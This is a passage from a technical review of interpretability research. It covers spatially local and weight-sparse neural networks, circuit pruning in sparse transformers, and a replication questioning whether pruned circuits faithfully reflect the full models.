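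The 400 hidden neurons sit on a 20 by 20 grid. All weights and biases have an L1 penalty, and the connections between hidden neurons have an additional penalty for length:

$$A \sum_{p,q} D_{pq}\,|W_{pq}| ,$$

where $D_{pq}$ is the number of grid steps between neurons $p$ and $q$, divided by 20. (The paper's formula divides by 400, but its reported distances only make sense with 20.) With $A = 1$, the combined penalty on a weight is 1.05 times its size between adjacent neurons and 2.9 times its size between opposite corners.

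The recurrent layer, like a transformer's residual stream, needs one arrangement that suits both incoming and outgoing connections, because each neuron both sends and receives through $W$. Swapping two neurons means swapping two rows and two columns of $W$, along with the matching parts of $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$.

After training, only about 100 neurons mattered for the tasks, and these had clustered in the middle of the grid. Longer connections were generally weaker, except for a group of fairly strong ones about 12 steps long. Liu and colleagues think these connect different modules.

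### Whether neighbours do similar jobs

Liu and colleagues measured how much each neuron's activity varied during each of the 20 tasks, then grouped neurons with similar profiles of variation into functional clusters. They did not use the neurons' positions to form the clusters, so they could then check whether neurons in the same cluster were also close together.

The two measures were the share of isolated neurons, which have no member of their own cluster among the eight surrounding neurons, and the average size of a cluster on the grid. The baseline for both was 10,000 random shuffles of the important neurons. The BIMT network scored clearly lower than its shuffled copies on both measures, which means that its functional clusters were also spatial clusters. Crowding in the middle of the grid can't explain this result, because the shuffles reused the same positions. Networks trained with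 L1 or with no penalty looked no different from their shuffled copies.

The BIMT result is informative because the penalty depends on weights and distances, not on what neurons do. The L1 result is much less informative because L1 treats every position alike, so its neurons end up in an arbitrary order and shuffling them again makes no systematic difference. An L1 network could have equally distinct functional clusters whose members are scattered across the grid. Testing this would require rearranging the neurons after L1 training to shorten the connections, then measuring the clusters again, which the study doesn't do.

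The closer match Soligo and colleagues found between weight-based and activity-based groups partly fills the gap, because it doesn't depend on the neurons' positions. It suggests that the length penalty can bring structure and function closer together as well as make the network diagram tidier, although their networks were small MLPs.

### Performance at equal sparsity

Liu and colleagues compared BIMT with L1 over a range of sparsity levels, which is fairer than comparing one network of each kind. On the 20 by 20 grid, BIMT had a lower error than L1 for the same number of active neurons and for the same total length of active connections. The comparison by length favours BIMT because BIMT trains the network to shorten its connections and L1 doesn't, so the number of active neurons is a more neutral measure.

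BIMT did not have this advantage in the variations in the appendices. BIMT and L1 had a similar trade-off between error and sparsity when the neurons were arranged on a line instead of a grid, and also on a harder set of 84 tasks. The harder set is a better test of locality, because a network can solve the original 20 tasks using only connections from each hidden neuron to itself, which have zero length. The functional clusters were still spatially grouped in both variations.

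The abstract's claim of "superior performance" is therefore too broad, but the results suggest that locality can be added to sparsity with little or no further loss of performance. This makes BIMT's higher losses in the formula experiments less concerning, since the comparison with L1 there did not hold sparsity fixed.

In the recurrent network, locality mainly made the organisation easier to see. Neurons with similar roles were next to each other, so a coloured map of the grid showed groups that L1 would have left scattered. Liu and colleagues did not extract circuits or switch off individual clusters, so the map shows which groups to study but does not establish what each one computes.

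## OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers

The experiments with wiring costs used small networks and no text. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code, without penalising distance but with much greater sparsity. They used an L0 constraint, and in the sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

The models follow the design of GPT-2. Most have eight layers, 2,048 residual channels and a context of 256 tokens. Two OpenAI models wrote the training data, which consist of 10 billion tokens of deliberately simple, repetitive Python and 25 billion tokens closer to ordinary code. The team hoped the simple code would make circuits easier to find in small models, but did not test this.

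### Keeping only the largest weights

An ordinary optimiser ignores a limit on the number of nonzero weights, so Gao and colleagues enforce the limit after every training step. AdamW, a standard optimiser, first changes all the weights by some amount $\Delta W$. The training code then keeps the $k$ entries of each matrix with the largest absolute values and sets the others to zero:

$$W \leftarrow \mathrm{Top}_k\,(W + \Delta W).$$

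The number of nonzero weights kept, $k$, is the same fraction of the entries in every matrix. Suppose a row of four weights with $k = 2$ has the values 0.50, −0.30, 0 and 0, and an update changes them to 0.48, −0.27, 0.31 and 0.05. The third weight is now larger in magnitude than the second, so it stays and the second becomes zero. The fourth goes back to zero.

Because a removed weight starts from zero again at the next step, it can return only if a single update makes it larger in magnitude than the smallest weight kept. The optimiser keeps running averages of the gradients for all weights, including those at zero, so the update for a connection that would be consistently useful can grow over time. But those averages level off, and a weight that needs many small steps to return will never do so. This may be one reason Gao and colleagues suspect that their method explores possible sets of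 connections inefficiently.

It also helps explain why training doesn't start with a sparse network, whose wiring would depend largely on the random starting weights. Every weight can be nonzero at first, and the limit on nonzero weights then falls steadily over the first half of training, or the first 80 per cent for the largest and sparsest models. The learning rate, which sets the size of the updates, includes a factor of $1/\sqrt{L_0}$, where $L_0$ is the current number of nonzero weights, so a hundredfold drop in $L_0$ makes the factor ten times larger. Without this adjustment, lowering the limit gradually brought no benefit.

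The team also tried the smooth approximation to the L0 count that Christos Louizos and colleagues proposed in 2018. It gave a slightly higher loss at every level of sparsity.

The method keeps or removes weights based only on their size, so the order of the residual channels is arbitrary, as in an ordinary transformer. Neighbouring channels, such as 985 and 986, are no more closely related than any other two. This avoids the compromise over a shared order for the residual stream, and the model can be as wide as the hardware allows. However, related units are not necessarily near each other, so anyone studying the network has to start from a known unit and follow its connections.

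### The parts around the sparse matrices

Several other design choices make the sparse models trainable or easier to read. Gao and colleagues tested many of them separately:

| Component | Purpose | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse embedding, unembedding and biases | Lets width grow while the number of nonzero weights stays fixed | A scheduling bug made these turn sparse abruptly in mid-training; fixing it made the models very slightly worse, so the bug stayed |
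| Dense bigram table | Stores which token tends to follow which | Lowers the loss |
| RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm | Keeps zeros at zero | No comparison |
| Heads of 16 channels | Gives each head a narrower job | Heads seemed easier to interpret, but run less efficiently |
| Attention sinks, in some models | Let a head attend to nothing | Cleaner attention circuits, with little effect on loss |
| One activation in four kept | Reduces overlap between concepts | Some activation sparsity helps, too much hurts |
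| At least four weights per neuron | Prevents neurons from losing all their connections | Raises the loss, with an unclear effect on interpretability |
| No position encoding, in most models | Simplifies the network | Roughly neutral for the loss |

The bigram table adds a number to each candidate next token's final score, based only on that candidate and the latest token. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries, all of which can be nonzero. The sparsest models have only 0.9 million nonzero weights elsewhere, so the reported counts must leave the table out, and the "one weight in 1,000" figure covers only the rest of the network. Leaving it out seems reasonable, because the table's meaning is obvious and it frees the attention layers and MLPs from memorising common token pairs.

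RMSNorm divides the residual vector by its typical size:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)_j = \gamma_j\,\frac{h_j}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_i h_i^2 + \epsilon}} .$$

With $\gamma_j = 1$, RMSNorm turns the vector $(3, 0, 0, 0)$ from the LayerNorm example into $(2, 0, 0, 0)$. The trained factor $\gamma_j$ can also be folded into the next matrix by multiplying column $j$ by it, which leaves every zero in place. Some hidden dependence between channels remains because they share a divisor. If the second channel rises from 0 to 1, the first output falls from 2 to about 1.90.

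An attention sink adds a trained constant $b$ to the denominator of the softmax:

$$A_{ts} = \frac{e^{z_{ts}}}{e^{b} + \sum_u e^{z_{tu}}} ,$$

where $z_{ts}$ is the score between tokens $t$ and $s$. In an ordinary head the shares have to add up to one, so the head always copies something. With a sink, a head whose scores are all far below $b$ copies almost nothing.

Activation sparsity works like weight sparsity. At each point where one matrix's output passes to the next, the model keeps only the quarter of the activations with the largest absolute values. Sparse weights encourage sparse activations even without this rule. In models with fewer nonzero weights, a few large values dominate the residual stream more strongly.

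Gao and colleagues are unsure whether they would keep the minimum of four weights in future. The minimum may preserve neurons that have no useful function, which would make a random sample of neurons look less interpretable than the useful ones are. They also ran their experiments at different times with slightly different settings, so one can't add up the separate effects or freely compare numbers between tests.

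### Counting the edges of a circuit

To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks in which a piece of Python code has two possible next tokens. In one, the model has to close a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. In others, it chooses between `enumerate` and `range` in a loop, or between a colon and a comma depending on whether the code is inside a dictionary or a list.

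They then look for the smallest circuit that can do each task. A node is one MLP neuron, one query, key or value channel, or one residual channel at the point where a layer reads it or writes to it. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. A neuron that reads one channel and writes to one channel makes a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

The pruning algorithm gives every node $i$ a trainable number $\tau_i$ and a switch $m_i$, which is 1 if $\tau_i$ is positive and 0 otherwise. A node that is switched off keeps its average activation $\bar{x}_i$ over the training data, whatever the input:

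$$x_i' = m_i x_i + (1 - m_i)\,\bar{x}_i .$$

The model's own weights stay fixed while training adjusts the numbers $\tau_i$ to minimise

$$\ell_{\text{task}} + c \sum_i m_i ,$$

where $c$ is the price of a node. Gradient descent can't handle the switches directly, since a small change in $\tau_i$ usually leaves $m_i$ as it was and the gradient is zero. The algorithm therefore uses the real switch to compute the output, but pretends it was a smooth curve when computing the gradient. This found much smaller circuits than ranking the nodes by their estimated effect on the loss.

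The same switches apply to every prompt and every token, so the resulting circuit covers the whole task, not a single sentence. A final search sets the number of nodes so that the task loss is exactly 0.15. Guessing between two answers gives a loss of 0.69, and a loss of 0.15 corresponds to about 86 per cent confidence in the right answer if the model is equally sure every time. A last adjustment rescales the output scores, because pruned models are often over- or underconfident. Gao and colleagues say it's unclear whether this adjustment is justified in general. They ran the procedure 256 times for each combination of model and task to find good settings.

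The interpretability score is the geometric mean of the circuits' edge counts across the 20 tasks. This keeps one complicated task from dominating the score. For circuits of 10 and 1,000 edges, the geometric mean is 100, while the ordinary average is 505.

### Circuits one-sixteenth the size

For the main comparison, Gao and colleagues took a sparse and a dense model with about the same pretraining loss, so the two predicted ordinary code about equally well. They pruned both to a range of task losses. At any given loss, the sparse model's circuits had roughly one-sixteenth as many edges as the dense model's. Removing a circuit from the sparse model while leaving the rest intact badly damaged the model's performance on the task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

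Part of the sixteenfold difference comes from the measure itself. The algorithm removes nodes, but the score counts the edges between those that remain. If 50 nodes in one layer feed 50 in the next, a dense model has 2,500 edges between them and a sparse model may have a few dozen. Nainani's digit classifiers had the same problem. The comparison is fairer here because the two models are equally good at their main job and a person tracing the sparse circuit has fewer connections to check. The score doesn't measure whether each node means something a person would recognise. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a later replication, also questions whether the pruned circuits match the model's real computation.

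Even these relatively small circuits have roughly 500 to 4,000 edges on average in the comparison of sparse models of different sizes. That is far more than the three circuits that Gao and colleagues analysed by hand, which they chose because they looked simple. Analysing each of the three took a researcher about a day, including removing leftover nodes that the algorithm had missed.

### How the model closes a string

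The first of the three circuits chooses between `")` and `')` at the end of a string. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to describe completely. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a summary for general readers, divides the computation into four steps:

1. The embedding records the opening token in two residual channels, 205 and 207. One channel represents a double quote and the other a single quote.
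2. In the first MLP, neurons 863 and 2790 detect the two kinds of quote. The MLP turns this into two new signals. Channel 985 is positive after either kind, so it marks where a string begins. Channel 460 is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
3. In a later attention layer, head 82 uses channel 985 as its key and channel 460 as its value. The final token attends to the opening quote and copies its type.
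4. The head writes the result to channel 83, which the unembedding converts into a score for each closing token.

Six of the 12 nodes are in the MLP: the two channels it reads, its two neurons, and the two channels it writes to. The other six are in the attention layer: the two channels the MLP wrote to, counted again when attention reads them, the query, key and value channels, and the channel for the result. Six of the edges are in the MLP and three are in the attention layer. The edge count excludes the embedding and unembedding entries, which connect tokens to channels rather than nodes to each other.

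The attention step works because the query is nearly constant. Whatever the last token is, it looks for a token with a large key, and only opening quotes have one. For example, if the opening quote has a score of 6 and the 20 tokens after it have scores of 0, the quote's share of the attention is

$$\frac{e^6}{e^6 + 20} \approx 0.95 .$$

The head then copies almost the full value from the opening quote. To check the simplification, Gao and colleagues replaced the query with a constant on all the training text, not only on the task. This raised the loss by 0.000026 per token, less than a fifth of the increase from setting the query to zero.

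The two neurons, the shared query-key channel and the value channel have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses nine of them. The other 32 are few enough for a person to check, and Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could find such a circuit without starting from a task. On ordinary code, channel 83 is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere. However, Gao and colleagues picked this channel as a good example, and some other nodes in the circuit also respond to unrelated things.

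### Counting brackets

In the second task, the model has to close a list with `]` or a nested list with `]]`. The embedding of an opening bracket writes to three residual channels. An attention head in layer 2 sums these in one value channel, which marks every opening bracket. The head's query is almost zero, so it attends to all tokens equally and writes the average of the marks to channel 1249 as a measure of nesting depth. A head in layer 4 uses the depth as its query and compares it with a strong attention sink. If the depth is high enough, attention moves away from the sink, and the head writes a signal for `]]` to channel 1079.

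The weak point is that attention averages, whereas counting needs a sum. Gao and colleagues explain that a sink helps to approximate one. If the sink weighs as much as 100 tokens and there are $d$ opening brackets among $n$ tokens, the depth signal is

$$\frac{d}{100 + n} ,$$

which changes slowly as long as $n$ is small. Suppose that the model prints `]]` when the signal exceeds 1/80, or 0.0125. After 20 tokens, a flat list with one opening bracket gives 0.0083 and a nested one with two gives 0.0167, so both answers are right. After 80 tokens, the nested list gives only 0.0111 and the model closes it with a single bracket. (The numbers are illustrative, but the real circuit has the same form.)

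Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and then found it in the unpruned model. As they lengthened the lists towards 70 elements, the activation of channel 1249 fell, and the model began to choose `]` for nested lists. They also predicted that a stray opening bracket in an earlier comment would raise the average, and adding one made the model close a flat list with `]]`.

The analysis of the counting circuit predicted mistakes on new inputs, which is the strongest evidence that any of the three circuit analyses is useful. A wrong description could still fit the examples it came from. Dense models of similar ability make the same mistake on long lists, which suggests that the sparse model's method of counting is not peculiar to sparse training, although it doesn't show that the dense models use the same circuit.

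The description is less complete than the one for strings. It leaves out 11 attention channels in layer 3 and 48 MLP neurons in layer 7. Layer 3's attention partly duplicates the work of layer 2, and Gao and colleagues removed it and rescaled channel 1249 to compensate. They warn that careless rescaling can hide superposition. Here, replacing layer 3's contribution to the channel with a multiple of layer 2's raised the pretraining loss by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 for removing it altogether, so most of the contribution does seem redundant.

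### Tracking the type of a variable

The third circuit deals with a variable called `current`, which the code defines as either a set (`set()`) or an empty string. Many lines later, the model has to follow the name with `.add` for a set or `+=` for a string.

A single attention step can't easily do this. Attention from the later mention of `current` could find tokens with the same name, but the type is in the next part of the definition, the token `set()`. The model uses two heads. A head in layer 4 copies the variable's name into the vector of the `set()` token, which then contains both the name and the type. At the later mention, a head in layer 6 uses the name to find that vector and copies the type from it.

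Gao and colleagues are less sure of this account than of the other two, and they call it a partial explanation. The number of edges also shows how much harder the bracket and variable circuits would be to find without a task:

| Circuit | Parts in the explanation | Edges from these parts to the whole network | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing strings | 2 neurons, 1 query-key channel, 1 value channel | 41 | "Confident" |
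| Counting brackets | 6 channels | 283, plus 1,217 from the parts left out | "Reasonably confident" |
| Variable types | 4 query-key channels, 3 value channels | 100 | "Believe" |

### Sparsity, width and performance

Gao and colleagues trained models with between 0.9 and 14.8 million nonzero weights and up to 1.9 billion weights in total. When they reduced the number of nonzero weights in a model of fixed size, its circuits shrank, but it predicted code less well. When they made the model wider and kept the number of nonzero weights the same, its circuits shrank and it predicted code better.

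Width helps because it gives the nonzero weights more possible positions. Recording the positions of $L_0$ nonzero weights among $N$ possible ones takes about $L_0 \log_2 N$ bits, so a model with 16 times as many possible positions has four more bits per nonzero weight. It also has fewer connections per neuron and more channels in which to keep concepts apart. Under the superposition hypothesis, a dense model might be simulating a large sparse network, and widening the sparse model is a step towards that network.

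Training on more text lowered the pretraining loss but generally made the circuits larger, and so harder to read. Gao and colleagues also tried a stricter test, in which every node of a circuit could take only two values, as if each concept were either present or absent. The results were noisy, but models with more nonzero weights tended to pass more easily, the reverse of the result for circuit size. Some understandable nodes fail this test because they need more than two values. Nesting depth, for example, needs at least three: outside a list, in a list, and in a list within a list.

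Milder sparsity need not reduce performance much, as the LLaMA-type models of Zhang and colleagues show. Their method is a form of Cannistraci-Hebb training, which borrows a principle from neuroscience: neurons that are active together form connections. At intervals during training, it removes weak connections and adds the same number elsewhere. It chooses the new ones from the shape of the network alone, without gradients. A missing connection between $u$ and $v$ receives the score

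$$\sum_z \frac{i_z}{e_z} ,$$

where $z$ runs over the neurons on three-step paths between them, $i_z$ is one plus the number of $z$'s connections inside the group around the pair, and $e_z$ is one plus the number leading out of it. Tightly knit groups therefore gain connections. The method draws new connections at random, favouring high scores, because always taking the highest ones led it to remove and regrow the same connections.

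Locality plays a small part here. The initial network can favour connections between neurons at similar positions in neighbouring layers, with a setting for how many go elsewhere, but training does not penalise long connections.

The table shows results for LLaMA language models, using the better of the method's two variants. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.

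| Model size | Dense | 30% of connections | 5% of connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 26.56 | 27.62 | 35.10 |
| 130 million | 19.27 | 19.85 | 25.07 |
| 1 billion | 14.62 | 14.53 | Not tested |

With 30 per cent of the connections, the two smaller models are 3 to 4 per cent worse than dense ones, and the largest is slightly better. That advantage is small, since the other variant scored 15.41 at that size. With 5 per cent of the connections, perplexity is about 30 per cent higher, and Gao and colleagues' sparsest models keep far less than 5 per cent.

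Zhang and colleagues didn't look for circuits or test whether neurons became easier to interpret. Their sparsity level is too mild to expect much improvement. A neuron that could take input from 2,048 channels would still use about 600, compared with about 20 if the model kept one weight in 100. They also left the embedding and output layers dense. Their results show that a language model can work without most of its connections, but leave open whether it can work with few enough to be interpretable.

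### Why sparse models are so expensive

A weight-sparse transformer needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of similar ability. Most of its weights are zeros, but the hardware still processes them. Graphics processors get most of their speed from units that multiply dense blocks of numbers. On an Nvidia H100, these units perform about 989 trillion operations per second, while the rest of the chip performs about 60 trillion. Skipping the zeros means giving up the fast units, so it saves time only if it removes well over nine-tenths of the work. Gao and colleagues found that skipping saves time when fewer than about 1 per cent of the weights are nonzero.

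Nvidia's chips also have a fast mode for matrices in which at least two of every four neighbouring entries are zero. This mode can at most double the speed, and the gain was usually smaller in tests.

Training has other inefficiencies that better multiplication would not remove. The method needs an update for every possible weight, including the zeros, to decide which weights to keep, and AdamW stores two running averages for each. Gao and colleagues tried keeping these averages for only the most important weights, but the models got worse. The network is also still becoming sparse during the first half of training. Many neurons stop working during training, which wastes part of the network's width.

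Some of this inefficiency is a matter of engineering, as the team says it prioritised running experiments quickly over optimising its code. But engineering can only help so much, because a chip built for sparse models would need wiring to bring any weight to any arithmetic unit, and that wiring takes up space that a chip for dense models can use for calculation. Gao and colleagues conclude that sparse models will never be as efficient as dense ones, and that nobody is likely to train a frontier model this way.

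### Beyond tens of millions of weights

Gao and colleagues' more modest longer-term aim is to train one fully interpretable model at about the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and use it to learn what to look for in larger models. A sparse model might need fewer weights than GPT-3 to reach the same level, but GPT-3 has 175 billion, more than 10,000 times as many as their largest sparse models have nonzero ones.

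Besides the computation required, it is hard to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues report this difficulty in the 2025 paper and again in the version for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. No larger weight-sparse language model seems to have appeared by the end of 2026.

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) kept the weights dense and made the activations sparse instead. They trained five-layer models on short children's stories. In their main model, each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, of which only eight are active for any token. To test how readable the neurons were, they had a language model describe what activates a neuron and then use the description to predict where the neuron is active. The predictions were right 86.6 per cent of the time, compared with 60.5 per cent for a dense model with the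 same loss and 50 per cent for guessing.

Width made up for sparsity here too. Across 35 models, the loss followed

$$\ell \approx 1.696\, M^{-0.038} K^{-0.015} ,$$

where $M$ is the number of MLP neurons divided by the number of residual channels, and $K$ is the number of active neurons. Cutting $K$ from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3 per cent, and making the MLPs 2.3 times as wide cancels the increase. This is much cheaper than weight sparsity, but the formula comes from very small models, and about a quarter of the neurons in the widest and sparsest one were never active.

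The circuits also look small: Korznikov and colleagues needed a median of 12 neurons to reproduce at least 95 per cent of the model's confidence in its prediction, and succeeded on 14 of 15 prompts. But each circuit explains a single prompt, whereas Gao and colleagues' circuits have to work for a whole task. An edge between two neurons represents a measured influence that may pass through many dense weights, and the attention layers have no comparable breakdown. Sparse activations therefore make it easier to say what a neuron responds to, but they don't provide a short list of weights that explains why.

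## Whether the small circuits show what the model does

A pruned circuit has to give the right answers on its task, but it may reach them differently from the full model. If it does, its small size is no evidence that the model is simple. Gao and colleagues relied on pruning to show that circuits in sparse models are one-sixteenth the size of those in dense models, so their result is open to this objection. In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), Jacob Drori repeated the experiment and tested whether the circuits were faithful to the full models.

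### A replication on short stories

Drori trained one dense and three sparse two-layer transformers on two billion tokens of SimpleStories, a collection of simply worded stories. The dense model had 128 residual channels and 1.4 million weights. The sparse models had 1,024, 3,072 and 4,096 channels and kept one weight in 64, 200 and 500 respectively, leaving each with between 0.5 and 1.3 million nonzero weights.

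| Task | Example | Smaller circuits in the sparse models? |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the pronoun for a name | "when leo ran to the beach, he" | Yes |
| Choose the pronoun for the first of two names (a simplified indirect-object task) | "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him" | Yes |
| End a sentence with a question mark or a full stop | "why do you want that key?" | In two of the three, and by less |

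Drori measured circuit size by counting nodes, whereas Gao and colleagues counted edges. Counting edges automatically favours sparse models, so Drori's replication is more convincing in that respect. It is rougher in others, because the models did not have equal numbers of nonzero weights.

The circuits also looked interpretable. In the indirect-object circuit, for example, an attention head attends mostly to the start of the prompt, detects the gender of the first name, and lowers the score for "him" if the name is female. But the activations behind this explanation came from the pruned model, and several of them differed in the full model.

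### Where the circuits and the model part ways

Drori tested pruning on a nonsense version of the pronoun task, in which the right next word is "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A good language model would not continue "when leo went to the woods," with "is", but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, or about 95 per cent confidence in the required word. Reaching a similar loss on the real task took about 10 nodes.

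The real behaviour was easier to find than the invented one, which is somewhat reassuring. But 30 nodes are very few out of the roughly 22,500 in a two-layer model with 1,024 channels and the usual layer proportions. There are about $10^{98}$ ways to choose 30 nodes from that many, so a good search can assemble a behaviour that the model never had. Earlier researchers had used similar methods to get good performance on vision tasks from networks with random weights.

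Another circuit, for the real pronoun task, left out an important attention pattern. All its attention nodes belong to one head, which in the full model attends from the last token to the name. The circuit has no query or key nodes, so the head attends to every token equally. It still works because its value nodes are strongly active on names and almost inactive elsewhere, so the average contains little besides the name. Drori points out that the full model could not have used this shortcut. But a simplified attention pattern does not always mean that a circuit misrepresents the model. Fixing the query in Gao and colleagues' string-closing circuit barely affected the full model.

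Some nodes also changed their function after pruning:

| Node | In the pruned circuit | In the full model |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0, node 1651 (indirect-object task) | Negative on female names | Positive on male names |
| Attention output 244, layer 1 (indirect-object task) | On the last token, positive only if the first name is female | On the last token, unrelated to the first name |
| MLP output 1455, layer 1 (question marks) | Negative on questions, near zero otherwise | On the last token, unrelated to whether the sentence is a question |

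The change in node 1651 is fairly mild, since its activation is higher for male names than for female ones in both the circuit and the model. The changes in the other two nodes are more serious because a reader of the circuit would attribute a function to them that they don't have in the model.

The last test used prompts outside the pruning data. Drori pruned the indirect-object task only on prompts whose two names had opposite genders. Two rules give the right answer on all of these prompts, but only one still works when the genders match:

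| First name | Second name | Right answer | Gender of the first name | Opposite of the second name's gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| leo | mia | him | him | him |
| rita | alex | her | her | her |
| leo | alex | him | him | her |
| rita | mia | her | her | him |

The full model, with 3,072 channels, was right on 89 per cent of opposite-gender prompts and 81 per cent of same-gender ones, so it must mainly use the first name. Drori pruned it 100 times with different random seeds, and 77 of the circuits reached a loss below 0.15. Many of the 77 gave the right pronoun a probability close to zero on same-gender prompts, as the wrong rule would predict.

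Adding same-gender prompts to the pruning data would rule out these circuits, but a researcher would first have to think of the alternative rule. The wrong rule may also have some basis in the model, because accuracy fell by eight points when the genders matched. The second name may weakly influence the model's answers, and pruning may have kept only that influence.

Gao and colleagues' bracket-counting circuit did much better on unfamiliar prompts, where it correctly predicted the full model's mistakes. This is evidence for that circuit, but they did not check most of the circuits in their size comparison this way.

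### How normalisation amplifies a weak signal

Normalisation may explain how so few nodes produce such confident answers. Removing most nodes makes the residual vector smaller, so the final normalisation divides it by a smaller number and scales up whatever is left.

For example, suppose 20 nodes each add 0.05 to a channel that favours the right answer, for a total of 1, and the vector's typical size is also 1. Normalisation divides the signal by that size, which leaves it at 1. If the unembedding then multiplies it by 4 to give the right answer's lead, the model gives that answer a probability of 98 per cent. Suppose pruning keeps only two of the 20 nodes, so the signal drops to 0.1. If the vector's typical size also shrinks to 0.1, normalisation brings the signal back to 1, and the circuit gives the right answer the same probability as the full model does. With the full model's divisor,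 the lead would be 0.4 and the probability only 60 per cent.

Drori tested this by running the full model on each batch of text, saving its divisors, and using them in the pruned model. The circuits needed to reach a given loss became much larger. Freezing the divisors had a mixed effect on faithfulness. It made the indirect-object circuits work better on same-gender prompts in the model with 3,072 channels, but worse in the one with 1,024. Drori still considers freezing the right choice in principle, and warns that chance may have given one model better pruning settings than the other, since all 100 runs for a given model used the same settings.

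The rescaling of output scores at the end of Gao and colleagues' pruning can also turn a small lead into a confident answer.

Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, accounted for the problem when comparing circuits in vision transformers. One rule allowed a layer's divisor to grow during ablation but not to fall below its value in the full model. A second required the circuits to reproduce the model's own decisions, including its mistakes. The second rule would exclude nonsense tasks, since the full model doesn't give the nonsense answers.

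With these precautions, and with circuits that matched their models equally well, sparse models had no advantage. A circuit for recognising one class of image contained 15.0 per cent of the nodes in the dense model and between 15.6 and 15.9 per cent in models with 70 or 90 per cent of their weights removed. Sparse weights alone therefore don't guarantee circuits with fewer nodes. This doesn't refute Gao and colleagues, because Zhang removed the weights after ordinary training, so the models never had to learn with few connections.

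### What removing a circuit can prove

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits are not fully faithful. Their standard is causal scrubbing, a test that Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022. It requires that performance stay the same when values of a node that the explanation treats as equivalent are exchanged, and when a node it treats as irrelevant is given any value that node takes on ordinary text. Their circuits met the first requirement only for some tasks. In early experiments, the second was much harder to meet than the mean-ablation test they used for pruning.

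They still think mean ablation is a reasonable test. It can put the model into a state that never occurs on real text, but they argue that this should harm performance much more often than help it, so it is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is. That would be a good argument if the nodes were chosen at random, but pruning searches for sets of nodes that perform well, so it will tend to find the rare cases in which an unnatural state helps, and the nonsense circuit seems to be one of them.

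Gao and colleagues also point out that removing a circuit damages the full model's performance. This is good evidence that the circuits contain nodes the model needs. It doesn't establish what those nodes do, and removing a node could damage the full model even if the node's function changes after pruning.

Drori also measured the share of the 20 most important nodes that appear in each circuit, ranking nodes by how much the loss rises when each is removed alone. Every circuit scored poorly, but many of the missing nodes were active almost everywhere and had no obvious meaning. Drori suspects that these nodes only keep the activations in their normal range, and so doesn't regard the low scores as decisive.

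The choice of replacement value also matters. Drori set removed nodes to zero (zero ablation) rather than to their averages (mean ablation) because this usually gave much smaller circuits, but later doubted the decision. Mean ablation might have been more faithful, but the circuit for the pronoun task would then have needed about 100 nodes. The problems found by the four tests therefore apply most directly to circuits found with zero ablation, and might be less severe in Gao and colleagues' own circuits. A commenter on the post reported that, by contrast, zero ablation generally gave larger circuits, so the effect on size may depend on the model.

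Activation patching between paired prompts can miss part of a mechanism. When the task is to track a variable's type, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching leaves the name in place and the circuit doesn't need the nodes that copy it. Gao and colleagues found that patching made good scores easier to achieve but gave less satisfactory circuits.

These disagreements are older than weight-sparse language models. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* identifies six ways ablation experiments often differ. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes replacing a node's activation with whichever constant gives the lowest expected loss, and reports smaller circuits with lower losses than earlier methods. Given Drori's results, this is doubtful evidence for the method, since an unfaithful circuit can also be small and accurate.

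### Ablation by an adversary

Drori blames the results on the pruning method and says they have little bearing on whether sparse training is promising. That is fair, but the main numerical evidence for sparse training came from this kind of pruning. Drori therefore suggests finding a better measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning method to meet it, and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits.

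One proposal came from a commenter who works on splitting a model's weights into simpler components. Ordinary pruning removes every node outside the circuit at once, so it can exploit nodes that normally cancel out. If one node raises the score for "is" by 5 and another lowers it by 5, the full model doesn't favour the word. A circuit that keeps only the first node does. The commenter suggested removing random subsets of the outside nodes, or letting an adversary choose the most damaging subset. If $R$ is the set of nodes outside the circuit, the adversarial version measures

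$$\max_{A \subseteq R}\; \ell_{\text{task}}(\text{model with the nodes in } A \text{ ablated}),$$

whereas ordinary pruning considers only $A = R$.

A nonsense circuit can't pass this test, because the adversary may leave $A$ empty, which restores the full model, and the full model fails the nonsense task. The adversary may also restore just the nodes that normally oppose the circuit's answer. The commenter says this makes freezing the normalisation unnecessary.

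If the adversary could choose a different subset for every prompt, it could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise, so the commenter's group makes it choose one subset for a whole batch. The test also wouldn't necessarily reject the wrong rule in the indirect-object task. If the full model contains a weak version of that rule, the rule could pass the test for every choice of $A$ on opposite-gender prompts.

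Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison of sparse and dense language models with this test. The best support for the test comes from *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which breaks the weights of a small language model into components. It reports that adversarial ablation seemed important for identifying which components affected the output.

Drori also called for similar checks on attribution graphs, which trace a dense model's computation through simpler substitute features. Drori expected these graphs to be more faithful, though, because their pruning doesn't directly minimise the task loss. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) gives some reason for concern, because in a toy model with a known mechanism, one type of substitute replaced a multi-step computation with a sum of single-step ones that gave the same answers.

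### Comparing circuits between models

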